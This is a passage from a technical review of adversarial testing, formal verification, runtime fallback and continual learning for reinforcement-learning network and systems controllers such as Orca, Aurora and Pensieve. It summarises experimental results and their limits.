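where the target is the performance of the controller under test and the reference is either the link's capacity or another controller's performance on the same trace. If the target reaches 20 megabits per second (Mbps) and the reference 80, the score is 0.75. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, describe both searches as minimising raw reward, but both in fact maximise a gap.

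AdvNet uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of complete traces and recombines and mutates the best, rather than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would have had to stay synchronized with two live runs, and small timing differences kept giving it mismatched information. Real code gives noisy results, so the highest-scoring trace among hundreds has often scored well by chance. AdvNet therefore spends the last tenth of its time re-running the 25 best candidates and dropping the weaker half after each round.

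Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 hand-designed controllers and found serious failures in many. With capacity as the reference, Cubic lost 46% of the available throughput on the worst traces, and BBR, a controller from Google, lost 79%. One of BBR's failures came from a bug in the Linux kernel. When latency dropped suddenly, later packets overtook earlier ones, and the receiver kept requesting a packet it already had until the sender stalled. A fair comparison of learned and hand-designed controllers therefore requires searching for failures in both.

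### CCLab's adversary

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared learned and hand-designed controllers in *CCLab*. The learned controllers were Orca and Canopy, a related design whose training includes formal verification. The hand-designed ones were Cubic, which reacts to packet loss; Vegas, which reacts to delay; Illinois, which reacts to both; and LP, which is meant to use only the capacity other traffic leaves free.

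At regular intervals, the controller reads its measurements and adjusts its congestion window, the amount of data it may have in transit. The adversary, also a reinforcement learner, observes the network and sets the next bandwidth. Mahimahi, a network emulator, then carries packets from real TCP code at that bandwidth. The new bandwidth changes the queue, which changes the controller's next measurements, and the adversary reacts to the result.

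Chen and colleagues first rewarded the adversary with the negative of the reward used to train Orca. In a preliminary test, it lengthened Orca's queues but cut BBR's throughput and queues together. Lower throughput with shorter queues may only be a different compromise between speed and delay, so they changed the reward to

−U − α · [queuing delay below τ]

where U is *utilisation*, the share of available bandwidth that the controller uses. The penalty α applies when recent queuing delay is below τ, its usual level without an adversary. The adversary therefore has to lower utilisation without emptying the queue.

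Bandwidth had to stay between 1 and 96 Mbps, and the average change per step over a sliding window could not exceed 48 Mbps. Without this second limit, the adversary jumped back and forth between the extremes. The limit is still loose, since two speeds picked at random from the range differ by only about 32 Mbps on average. If the window covers an even number of steps, the adversary can jump the full 95 Mbps at every other step, which averages 47.5 Mbps per step.

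### Results under adversarial bandwidth

Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept each adversary's most damaging trace, and ran every controller on all six traces. The table gives average utilisation.

| Controller | Random traces | Trace built against it | Worst of the six traces | Fall from random to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7 points |
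| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12 points |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 17 points |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18 points |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 19 points |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 30 points |

The learned controllers lost least, contrary to the usual expectation, but this ranking depends on running each controller on traces built for the others. On the traces built specifically against them, Cubic lost 7.7 points and Orca lost 10.1. Cubic's 19-point loss came from the trace built against Vegas. For four of the six controllers, including Orca, a trace built against something else did more damage than the one built against that controller. The searches for those four missed the worst case, so the true losses could be larger and might rank differently.

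Comparing controllers by the size of their fall also favours those that start lower. Illinois fell 18 points, but from almost 99%. Its average over the six adversarial traces is 87.6%, compared with 88.1% for Orca and 85.7% for Canopy. On the trace built against Orca, Cubic and Illinois both used more than 95% of the link, with shorter queues than Orca's.

Delay is used only to constrain the adversary, and the learned controllers did poorly on it. Canopy had the longest queuing delay on all six traces, and Orca had the second longest on five. A sender that keeps more data queued can use new capacity immediately, so some of the learned controllers' advantage in utilisation may come from keeping longer queues.

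LP's 30-point fall is partly intended behaviour, because LP is designed to give up bandwidth when queues grow and cannot distinguish a shrinking link from a competing sender. On the trace built against it, bandwidth rises and falls repeatedly, and each cycle leaves more data in the queue. After several cycles, LP's smoothed delay measurement crosses a threshold and LP cuts its window sharply. The window then grows back slowly until the next build-up triggers another cut. Orca used 93% of the bandwidth on the same trace.

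Chen and colleagues concluded that learned controllers do better because they follow bandwidth changes faster. They had first suspected that these controllers adjust more smoothly, but on the trace built against Canopy, the average change in window size was about 6,500 for Orca and 7,100 for Canopy, compared with between 160 and 950 for the others. Plots of Orca and Cubic on the same trace fit the speed explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly, for example by slowing Orca's adjustments. The results for Illinois also count against it, since Illinois changed its window far less than Orca did but used almost as much bandwidth on average.

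### Falsifying one measurement

In a separate experiment, the adversary didn't change the network but falsified the minimum round-trip time, the controller's estimate of the delay on an empty path. This is an observation attack, though Chen and colleagues present it as a test of sensitivity to bad measurements, not as a realistic threat. The table shows the loss of utilisation when the adversary could make the value up to 50% too high or too low.

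| Controller | 14 simulated traces | 3 cellular traces |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Orca (learned) | 7.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Vegas | 10.6 points | 11.5 points |
| BBR | 14.7 points | 7.0 points |

With errors of up to 5%, only BBR lost more than one point on the simulated traces.

The choice to falsify round-trip times matters a lot in this comparison. BBR multiplies its estimates of bandwidth and minimum round-trip time to decide how much data to keep in transit. At 48 Mbps and 20 milliseconds, the product is 120 kilobytes. If BBR measures 10 milliseconds instead, it aims for 60 kilobytes and leaves capacity idle. Orca's neural network has other inputs, so the same error should affect it less. Chen and colleagues also left out controllers that rely only on packet loss, because false round-trip times would barely affect them. The experiment therefore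 compared learned controllers with the hand-designed ones that depend most on round-trip time.

CCLab is reasonable evidence that Orca and Canopy cope with bandwidth swings about as well as good hand-designed controllers, and perhaps better. It is much weaker evidence about learned controllers in general. Orca runs a conventional TCP algorithm underneath its neural network, and the study did not include a controller like Aurora, in which the neural network alone sets the rate. The adversary varied only bandwidth, on a link with a 10-millisecond delay and one rule for buffer size. The bandwidth range also matches that of the traces used for Canopy, so the test may never have exposed Canopy to unfamiliar speeds.

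### Larger failures in other learned controllers

Hè and colleagues ran a similar search, called ReGuard, against three other learned controllers and found much larger losses. They compared each controller with the best of several reference policies on the same trace. For Sage, which learned congestion control from recordings of hand-designed controllers, the average gap was 64% on the traces ReGuard found and 1.7% on ordinary traces. For a load balancer from Park, a collection of learning problems in computer systems, the gaps were 43.5% and 0.3%. Pensieve also did far worse than its reference, a planner that computes the exact best bitrates over the next few chunks.

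When a few large jobs arrived before a stream of small ones, Park's controller sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers stood idle. A simple rule that picks the server with the earliest completion time sent 81% of the small jobs to fast servers.

These gaps are not directly comparable with CCLab's, because CCLab measures how far a controller falls from its own normal performance, while ReGuard measures how far it falls short of the best alternative. The best alternative may be a different rule on each trace, so a large gap does not show that any single rule would have been better overall. ReGuard's scenarios for Sage can also include packet loss. In one of these, Sage backed off after every loss and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR.

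Each gap is a lower bound on the controller's worst avoidable loss, since a reference policy did better under the same conditions. Hè and colleagues also prove that the search comes within ε + δ of the true worst case, where ε is the shortfall of the search and δ is the shortfall of the reference policies. But nobody knows ε for a neural network searching a huge space of traces, so the theorem cannot rule out a worse failure.

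### Repairing the controller

Chen and colleagues continued training Orca with adversarial traces included. When these made up 20% of the traces, Orca's utilisation on its adversarial trace rose from 85.49% to 91.66%, and its queuing delay fell from 61.5 to 57.8 milliseconds. On ordinary synthetic traces, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but delay also rose, from 14.2 to 21.0 milliseconds.

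The gain depends heavily on the mix:

| Share of adversarial traces | Utilisation on the adversarial trace | Utilisation on random traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 95.6% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 33.7% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 34.2% |

Elsewhere, the study reports 94.65% on random traces for the 20% mix, so retraining lowers performance by between one and five points. Chen and colleagues chose 20% by looking at these same results, so they probably make that mix look better than it is. They also tested the retrained Orca on the old trace, not against a new adversary.

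Hè and colleagues added simple rules that correct the network's action in risky states, without changing its parameters. One rule for Park makes a fast server available again when a slow one has a backlog and the cluster as a whole is lightly loaded. The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the gap in the three systems and slightly improved performance on ordinary traces. The team then searched again for failures of the protected controller, a stronger test than replaying old traces. After three rounds, the average gap for Sage was 3.8%.

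### Turning a requirement into a query

Verification starts from a requirement, such as "reduce the sending rate when the network is congested". Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, and Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked requirements of this kind for Aurora. Their version of Aurora has 30 inputs, 48 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten intervals:

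- **Latency gradient:** how fast delay is rising or falling.
- **Latency ratio:** current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far.
- **Sending ratio:** the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive.

A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero keeps it the same.

The engineer first has to define congestion in terms of these inputs. Amir and colleagues chose a link with a small buffer, which drops excess packets instead of queuing them. Delay therefore stays low and steady, but the sending ratio is at least 2 in all ten intervals. The engineer then negates the requirement and gives the solver the query

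is there an input x such that x meets these conditions and N(x) ≥ 0?

where N(x) is Aurora's output. If such an input exists, the solver returns it as a *counterexample*, a list of 30 numbers that makes Aurora hold or raise its rate under congestion. If none exists, the requirement holds for every input in the range, of which there are infinitely many.

The solver can cover them all because each hidden neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once the solver fixes which neurons are at zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. With 48 neurons there are 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Solvers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds, which often show that a neuron stays in one state throughout the range.

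### From one decision to a whole run

It may be acceptable for Aurora to hold its rate for one interval, but not indefinitely. To check behaviour over k successive decisions, Eliyahu and colleagues link k copies of the network, one for each decision. The inputs to neighbouring copies must match on the nine intervals that their histories share. A query on this chain can find violations within k decisions, but it cannot rule out later ones.

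Amir and colleagues closed this gap with *k-induction*. The solver searches for k bad decisions in a row, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, it cannot occur in a run of any length. For the congestion requirement, the proof succeeded at k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. So while this kind of congestion lasts, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions. This guarantee is weak because Aurora could still raise its rate in the other four.

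Another way to cover long runs is to find an *invariant*, a division of the system's states into two groups such that no transition leads from the first to the second. If all the starting states are in the first group and all the bad states are in the second, no run can reach a bad state. Finding a useful invariant is very hard in general, so Amir and colleagues searched for simple thresholds. An engineer sets an upper limit on the sending ratio, say 9. The solver checks whether Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten ratios lie between 5 and 9. If so, it tries 3 to 9. If not, it tries 7 to 9, and it keeps halving the gap in this way. The final threshold applies at every step of a run, so the solver can reuse it in later proofs.

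### What the solvers proved and disproved

| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Never lower the rate in excellent conditions | Counterexample found |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate if excellent conditions last | Proved |
| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate if heavy loss lasts | Proved |
| Pensieve | Raise the resolution when downloads are fast and the buffer is large | Counterexample found |
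| Pensieve | Avoid the highest resolution when downloads are slow and the buffer is small | Proved for downloads of 4 to 15 seconds per chunk |
| DeepRM | Do not wait when the cluster is empty and small jobs are queuing | Proved |
| DeepRM | Wait when the cluster is full | Disproved for queues of identical jobs |

For the first requirement, Amir and colleagues used the same halving method to calculate a limit on how far Aurora can lower its rate by mistake. The limit is useful because a controller that occasionally slows down by 1% is a much smaller problem than one that stops sending.

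The DeepRM result shows how a proof can explain a failure. Eliyahu and colleagues had found individual cases in which DeepRM chose to schedule a job on a full cluster. Amir and colleagues then proved that, when all five queued jobs are identical, DeepRM always ranks scheduling the second one above waiting, however busy the cluster is. It passed the empty-cluster test only because of this fixed ranking. The practical harm may be small, because in Mao and colleagues' original design, choosing a job that does not fit just moves the clock forward, as waiting does.

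### Choosing among trained networks

Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until the copies earned about the same reward as the original. Using the solver, they found that the copies had learned different rules. Under congestion, some copies failed to lower their rate only when the highest sending ratio in their recent history was at least twice the lowest. Others failed to lower it when the ratios went above a fixed level, even if the ratios were steady.

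Training reward does not distinguish these networks, but an operator could use the solver's results to choose between them. A network that fails only when the ratio varies would be safer on a link with severe but steady loss, while one that fails only above a high fixed level might do better where loss is mild but varies a lot. This use is promising, but Amir and colleagues did not test whether networks chosen this way perform better in unfamiliar conditions.

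*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that does not require knowing the right action. The test gives two copies of the same network slightly different inputs and checks how far their outputs can differ. For Pensieve, a requirement might be that small measurement errors never change the chosen bitrate by more than two of its six levels. Twelve ordered pairs of choices would break this rule, and the solver checks each pair separately over the whole input range. The method also checks the direction of change, for instance that higher measured throughput never leads to a much lower bitrate.

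### Verification during training

Canopy makes verification part of the training loop, so that training favours networks that satisfy stated requirements as well as earning reward. Verifying only after training can leave the engineer with a network to repair. In CCLab, Canopy lost less utilisation than Orca under both adversarial bandwidth and false measurements. But on random traces it used less bandwidth than Orca and had longer queues, so the two controllers differ in more than robustness. The retrained Orca, which had the advantage of training on adversarial traces, also beat Canopy by about five points on the trace built against Orca. No experiment has yet trained the same controller with and without verification and then run a new adversary against each version.

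### Limits of verification

Network size is the most obvious limit. In the worst case, the work doubles with every added neuron, so linking five copies of Aurora raises it from the order of 2^48 to 2^240. Eliyahu and colleagues put the upper limit for a single decision at tens of thousands of neurons. Many resource controllers are much smaller, with 20 neurons in DeepRM, 48 in Decima and 384 in Pensieve. But the tools also require particular types of neuron and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so Eliyahu and colleagues verified modified versions of the published systems. Even on small networks, a solver may run out of time. Zangooei and colleagues stop any query still running after ten minutes and record the answer as unknown.

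A proof is also only as useful as the requirement it checks. The requirement for Pensieve began as "lower the resolution when conditions are poor", but the formal version only forbids Pensieve from picking the highest of its six resolutions. A player that always picked the second highest would pass. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a controller with a constant output satisfies all their requirements. Verification can therefore rule out specific mistakes, but it cannot show that a controller performs well.

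The model of the environment is the hardest part to get right. Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately include transitions that could not happen on a real network. Proofs remain valid because a requirement that holds for every transition in the model also holds for the real ones, but some counterexamples may be impossible in practice. A precise model would avoid such counterexamples, but for a controller like Sage it would have to cover the Linux kernel's timing, acknowledgements and queues over hundreds of round trips, which Hè and colleagues consider intractable.

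The proofs for Aurora therefore describe how the neural network responds to its inputs, not what happens on the link. They do not cover throughput, several flows sharing a link, or falsified inputs. They also would not reveal a fault outside the neural network, like the kernel bug that stalled BBR. Engineers can find such faults only by running the real code.

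## Experiments with workloads that change

Verification covers only the conditions that engineers specify, and real demand can move outside them. For frozen controllers, researchers have looked for ways to detect the change and switch to a simpler controller. For controllers that keep learning, they have tried to prevent forgetting and limit the harm from exploration. Most of the experiments use simulators or emulators, where researchers can change the workload and know exactly when it changed.

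### A video controller on unfamiliar networks

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested Pensieve, the frozen video controller, on six sets of network conditions. Two were recordings of mobile networks, one in Norway and one in Belgium. For the other four, a program drew each throughput value independently from a fixed probability distribution. Rotman and colleagues trained a copy of Pensieve on each set and tested every copy on all six, which gave 6 matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. Their baseline was a buffer rule, which raises the bitrate when the player has more video in store. The score for a video was

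QoE = Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, Tₙ is how long playback froze while that chunk downloaded, and μ sets the penalty for freezing.

Pensieve beat the buffer rule in all six matched pairs. In the mismatched pairs it usually lost, and sometimes it did worse than a player that picked bitrates at random. The copies trained on the Belgian recordings and on one of the synthetic sets lost nine of their ten mismatched tests.

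Only two of the 30 mismatched pairs involve two real networks. In the synthetic sets, throughput at one moment is unrelated to throughput at the next, whereas real connections have periods of high and low throughput. The tests therefore show that a change of network can reverse the ranking, but they probably exaggerate how often it would. Field trials such as Puffer, a streaming service run by researchers, are better evidence of how often this happens.

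Hamadanian and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in controllers for web requests. They trained controllers on one day-long trace from a production web service and tested them on other traces. Latency was worse when the training and test traces differed, even when the two services had similar traffic and the simulator was otherwise perfect.

### Three warning signals

A system can limit such losses by switching to a fallback policy, but it first needs a running estimate of whether the learned controller's decisions are reliable. Rotman and colleagues compared three signals for making this estimate, with the buffer rule as the fallback.

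One signal is an unfamiliar state. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method for finding outliers, learns a boundary around most of the training data. During playback it receives the mean and spread of the last ten throughput measurements, collected over several successive chunks. If three samples in a row fall outside the boundary, the system switches to the buffer rule.

Another signal is disagreement among policies. Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve on the same data, starting from different random parameters. Each copy outputs a probability for each of the six bitrates. The signal adds up how far the copies' probabilities are from their average, after dropping the two most extreme copies. It measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

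The remaining signal is disagreement among value estimates. It uses a single policy and five networks, each of which estimates the total future reward that the policy will earn from the current state. After dropping the two most extreme estimates, the system computes

U = Σ |Vᵢ − V̄|

where V̄ is the average estimate. Estimates of 48, 50 and 52 give a disagreement of 4, and estimates of 20, 50 and 80 give 60. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree about situations that were common in it and to diverge elsewhere.

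For both kinds of disagreement, the switch depends on how much the measure varies over the last five chunks, not on how large it is. If the networks disagreed by the same large amount at every step, the buffer rule would never take over. These two signals might have performed better with a different trigger.

### What the fallback gains and costs

The system stops using the learned controller on familiar networks, where it is the better choice, if the threshold is too low, and keeps using it when it should not if the threshold is too high. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues adjusted the thresholds until all three versions got the same reward on matched networks, higher than the buffer rule's but lower than Pensieve's without a fallback.

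Whether the protection is worth the lost performance on familiar networks depends on how often networks are unfamiliar. Suppose Pensieve scores 10 points above the buffer rule on familiar networks and 40 below it on unfamiliar ones, while the protected version scores 6 above and 5 below. The protected version then has the higher average score if more than about one session in ten is on an unfamiliar network.

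Across the 30 mismatched pairs, all three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst scores. The unfamiliar-state detector had the highest average and worst-case scores. Disagreement among value estimates had the highest single score, because it can leave Pensieve in control on an unfamiliar network if the estimates agree. Disagreement among policies scored lower on average than choosing bitrates at random. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they would disagree even on familiar networks, and the threshold had to be high to allow for this.

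The unfamiliar-state detector also trained the fastest, in less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for a value network and eight hours for a policy. All three took only a few milliseconds per decision.

Rotman and colleagues did not test these signals against an attacker. An observation attack that keeps every measurement within its usual range could avoid triggering the unfamiliar-state detector. An attacker could also send unusual measurements to force the switch to the fallback policy. The loss would then be limited to the difference in performance between the two policies, provided the fallback does not rely on the same false measurements.

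### Rejecting uncertain outputs in other systems

*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to machine learning models for server provisioning, cluster management and the admission of storage requests. Its framework estimates the uncertainty of each output at run time and replaces outputs that are too uncertain with a safe fallback. No method of estimating uncertainty was best for all three tasks.

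The best way to run the fallback also varied with how quickly the task needed an answer. A fallback that uses few resources can run in parallel with the model, so its answer is ready if the system rejects the model's output. One that uses many has to run after a rejection, which saves resources but adds delay.

Some methods for estimating uncertainty attach the same margin of error to every prediction, although a model may be accurate for one kind of program and inaccurate for another. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) instead groups similar inputs and estimates the error for each group.

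*Deoxys* (2024) describes a production cloud system that estimates the effects of different ways of handling a faulty machine. When the estimated effect is close to zero and its confidence interval is wide, the system reverts to the operator's older policy. This happens for about 2.3% of requests. In a controlled comparison, turning the fallback on reduced interruptions to virtual machines by 18.1%, while downtime stayed similar. Deoxys uses causal inference rather than reinforcement learning, so this result supports the fallback mechanism but does not show how well a reinforcement learning controller would do with it.

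### Learning when to duplicate a request

A fallback limits losses, but if the workload has changed permanently, the system may stay on the simple rule indefinitely, and its dynamic regret can keep growing. To do better, the controller needs further training. Hamadanian and colleagues studied the difficulties of such training in a simulated web service with ten servers. A proxy sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. If no answer arrives within a time limit, the proxy sends a duplicate to another server and uses whichever answer comes first.

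In the simulator, one job in ten takes ten times as long as normal. Ignoring queueing delays, the slowest 5% of jobs all come from this group. If every slow job has a duplicate and slowdowns are independent, both copies are slow for only 1% of all jobs, so the 95th percentile of latency falls sharply. But duplicates add work, which lengthens the queues for all jobs when servers are busy. The best time limit depends on how many requests arrive and how large they are.

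Every half second, the controller picks one of six time limits, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns duplication off. Its reward is the negative of the 95th percentile latency in that half second. Learning a single workload takes about 728,000 decisions, or just over four days of operation.

Exploration during those days can be dangerous. If the controller duplicates too many requests, the queues may grow until every job takes more than 300 milliseconds. The controller then duplicates every request under any of the six time limits, and the queues can drain only if it turns duplication off. A controller that picks at random does this in one decision out of seven. Meanwhile, the queues keep growing into states it has never seen, so it cannot get enough experience in any one state to learn to turn duplication off. In some runs without protection, queues grew beyond tens of thousands of jobs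 and the controller never learned.

Hamadanian and colleagues added a safety monitor that turns duplication off when any queue exceeds 50 jobs and returns control to the agent when all queues are below 3. Without the monitor, latencies could be ten times higher than the worst latency with it. The monitor works well here because the engineers know which action is safe. Such a monitor is harder to design when every action has risks, as when an autoscaler can protect response times only by spending more money.

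A different safeguard, for video streaming, at first lets the learned controller pick bitrates only when the player's buffer is above a high threshold. Below it, a buffer-based rule picks them. The threshold then falls gradually. To give the controller practice with a nearly empty buffer, the system feeds it a buffer level lower than the real one. This is possible because the effect of each download on the buffer is easy to calculate. Without the safeguard, playback early in training froze for as long as the video itself lasted. Final performance was just as good with the safeguard as without it.

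### Exploring again and remembering

A learner usually explores a lot at first and then less and less. If the workload changes after exploration has ended, the controller only makes small adjustments to a policy that may be badly wrong. Hamadanian and colleagues found that constant low-level exploration produced poor policies and was hard to tune. They instead restarted exploration once for each new workload. In their tests, this led to a good policy for every workload, whereas exploring only at the beginning did not.

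The controller must therefore recognise when the workload is new. Hamadanian and colleagues built a change detector that uses job arrival rate and job size, which they knew to be important. The detector groups similar conditions and identifies the current group.

The detector also helps prevent catastrophic forgetting. The controller keeps a separate policy for each group and trains only the one in use, so learning a daytime policy cannot overwrite the night-time one. A 10% error rate in the detector did not harm performance.

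The speed of change has a large effect on forgetting. When each workload lasted as long as the controller needed to learn it, about four days, a single network forgot, even when its inputs included the arrival rate and job sizes. When workloads switched a thousand times faster, roughly every six minutes, a single network with those inputs did as well as separate policies. Its recent experience always included every workload, so it never trained on just one. Slow weekly or seasonal changes may therefore cause more forgetting than constant fluctuation.

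### Experience replay and generic change detection

Training on stored experience might let off-policy learners avoid forgetting without a detector. Hamadanian and colleagues tested this with a deep Q-network, the neural-network version of Q-learning, and four ways of managing the buffer that holds this experience.

| Experience in the buffer | Weakness in the tests |
|---|---|
| Recent decisions only | Forgot earlier workloads |
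| Nearly all decisions | Struggled with a workload that first appeared late |
| Equal samples from a large and a small buffer | Forgot a workload that had become rare |
| Equal samples from one buffer per workload | Did less well on a workload that first appeared late |

Keeping all past decisions in one buffer leaves a new workload underrepresented in the training data. If the buffer already holds a million decisions, the new workload makes up only 9% of the data after its first 100,000. Using a separate buffer for each workload corrects this imbalance, but the system then needs a detector for workload changes.

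Differences in reward size between workloads also caused problems. If latency is about 10 milliseconds under one workload and 500 under another, the same percentage error counts 2,500 times as much under the second, because training minimises squared errors. Without rescaling the rewards, the network fitted the slow workloads better and the fast ones worse.

Hamadanian and colleagues then used production traces with natural changes. On a trace that changed smoothly, their full system reduced tail latency by 22% on average compared with a single on-policy network, and by about half in the best case. Neither the deep Q-network nor a generic change detector beat the single network. All the methods had the safety monitor, so it does not explain the difference.

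The generic detector learns to predict how the system's state will change and starts a new policy when its predictions fail. With its default settings, it started hundreds of policies. Hamadanian and colleagues tuned it to start about as many as their own system did, but the detector still could not sort the conditions usefully. Queues vary a lot even under constant demand, so a bad prediction is weak evidence of a new workload. On a second trace, the workload also jumped too often for the detector, which needs each set of conditions to last for some time.

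These results may make the specialised detector look better than it would be in practice, because Hamadanian and colleagues fitted it to the trace itself, while an operator can fit one only to past traffic. Their tests on production traces also compared learning methods only with one another, so they do not show whether the system would beat a well-chosen fixed time limit. Re-evaluations of autoscalers on shifted workloads do include this kind of baseline.

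The video experiment did include a non-learning baseline, the buffer rule. Across five simulated groups of users, separate policies scored better than this rule and about as well as policies trained for each group in advance. A single learned policy did not beat the rule, so the gain over it depended on dealing with change.

### Holding old behaviour fixed

Separate policies work best when conditions fall into distinct groups, but demand often drifts without clear boundaries. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2024) introduced *locally constrained policy optimisation* (LCPO), which uses a single network. While the network learns from current conditions, LCPO keeps its decisions under different past conditions from changing much.

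Each round of training has the following steps:

1. The controller runs its current policy and collects a batch of recent experience.
2. LCPO draws old examples from a buffer and keeps those whose workload differs clearly from the recent batch. It judges this by a statistical distance, such as how far an old arrival rate is from the recent average compared with the usual variation.
3. It calculates which change to the network's parameters would most improve reward on the recent batch.
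4. It adjusts that change so that the network's output on the old examples stays nearly the same.
5. It halves the step until the policy's change is within set limits on both the old examples and the recent batch.
6. It adds the recent batch to the buffer, replacing old entries at random so that the buffer remains a fair sample of everything so far.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to solving

minimise L(θ; recent) subject to D(θ₀, θ; old) ≤ c

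where θ₀ and θ are the parameters before and after the update, L is the training loss, D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies on the old examples, and c is a small constant. If the buffer has too few examples that differ from the present, LCPO updates the network without the constraint.

Suppose an autoscaler learned to run two replicas at night and is now learning to handle daytime traffic. Ordinary training on daytime data would also change its night-time decisions, because they depend on the same parameters as the daytime ones. LCPO searches for an update that improves the daytime decisions without changing the night-time ones. Experience replay would train on the old rewards again, whereas LCPO needs only the old situations. It also holds the network to its latest decisions in those situations rather than its original ones, which may have been early mistakes.

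Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO on the request-duplication task and added two longer time limits. The table gives tail latency on two production workloads, so lower is better. The reference policies in the first row could replay every condition as often as needed before the test.

| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reference policy | 984 | 509 |
| LCPO, three settings | 1,048 to 1,076 | 586 to 617 |
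| On-policy learning (A2C) | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| Experience replay (DDQN) | 1,701 ± 47 | 633 ± 7 |
| Experience replay (SAC) | 1,854 ± 245 | 644 ± 27 |
| Generic change detection | 1,701 ± 112 | 678 ± 38 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 2,711 ± 232 | 724 ± 22 |

On the first workload, LCPO's latency was more than a third lower than that of any alternative and within 10% of the best reference policy. On the second, LCPO performed hardly better than ordinary on-policy learning, and one of its three settings performed slightly worse. LCPO's clearest advantage over on-policy learning may be consistency, since A2C's results varied widely between runs.

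LCPO also did best overall on a set of simulated machines that had to work in changing wind. However, on a robot-arm task called Reacher, both DDQN and elastic weight consolidation beat it under all four wind patterns. In the wind tests, a buffer of 500 examples out of at least 8 million was enough for LCPO.

LCPO requires that the controller can observe the changing conditions and that its actions do not affect them. An autoscaler's request rate usually meets both requirements. Hidden activity on a shared machine fails the first, and a rival sender that reacts to the controller fails the second. In the tests, each method also had a period to explore before scoring began, so the scores exclude any harm to users during that time.

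### Forgetting in newer types of learner

Newer learning algorithms still forget earlier tasks. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained three types of agent to park a simulated car in four layouts, one after another. The agents were PPO, which learns on-policy, SAC, which learns off-policy from a replay buffer, and Drama, which builds a model of the environment and trains inside that model. The layouts differ only in the angle of the spaces, so the experiment is a simple test of whether a small change causes forgetting, although parking is not resource allocation.

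PPO and Drama lost most of their ability at the first layout as soon as training moved to the second. SAC's replay buffer delayed the same loss until about 1.25 million steps. The buffer held a million steps, so examples of the first layout began to disappear from it at about the time SAC's performance fell.

The networks were large enough to hold all four skills. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the layouts at random during training, each agent did about as well as when it trained on each layout alone. Operators usually cannot train this way because they would need to know future conditions.

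They also tried *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) on PPO. This method adds a penalty to the training loss

Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after earlier training, Fᵢ estimates how important it was for the earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They measured forgetting by the average change in success rate on the first three layouts between the end of training on each one and the end of the whole sequence. Without EWC, the change was −0.904, an almost complete loss. The best EWC setting improved it only to −0.764.

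Nolle and colleagues conclude that off-policy methods suit changing environments better, while the request-duplication study favoured on-policy methods. These conclusions are compatible because Nolle and colleagues compared single networks, whereas the on-policy system in the request-duplication study had a detector and separate policies. Replay helps if the buffer still holds relevant past examples, but in both studies it failed when old examples became too scarce.

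In the parking study, Nolle and colleagues also found that a reward can stop working when conditions change. The original reward favoured a car that pointed in exactly the intended direction, which caused no trouble in the first three layouts. In parallel parking, a car facing the opposite way is parked just as well, but the reward required it to turn around. When they corrected the reward, the agent learned to stop beside the space. It succeeded only after they also retuned the training settings.

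### Loss of plasticity

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn something new. A network that has lost plasticity learns new conditions more slowly or less well than a newly initialised one would. This differs from forgetting, which makes a network do worse under old conditions. For example, an autoscaler has lost plasticity if it needs ten days to learn a holiday traffic pattern that a newly initialised copy learns in four, even if it still handles ordinary weekdays perfectly.

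This can happen when neurons stop responding. If training pushes a neuron's output to zero for every input, its gradient is also zero, and ordinary training no longer adjusts its weights. A network with many such neurons has less capacity left to adapt to new conditions.

Remedies for forgetting can make this problem worse. EWC protects old skills by resisting changes to the parameters that are important for them, but learning new skills may require changing them. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) that EWC tends to reduce a network's capacity to learn new tasks over time, because the standard version adds another penalty after each task.

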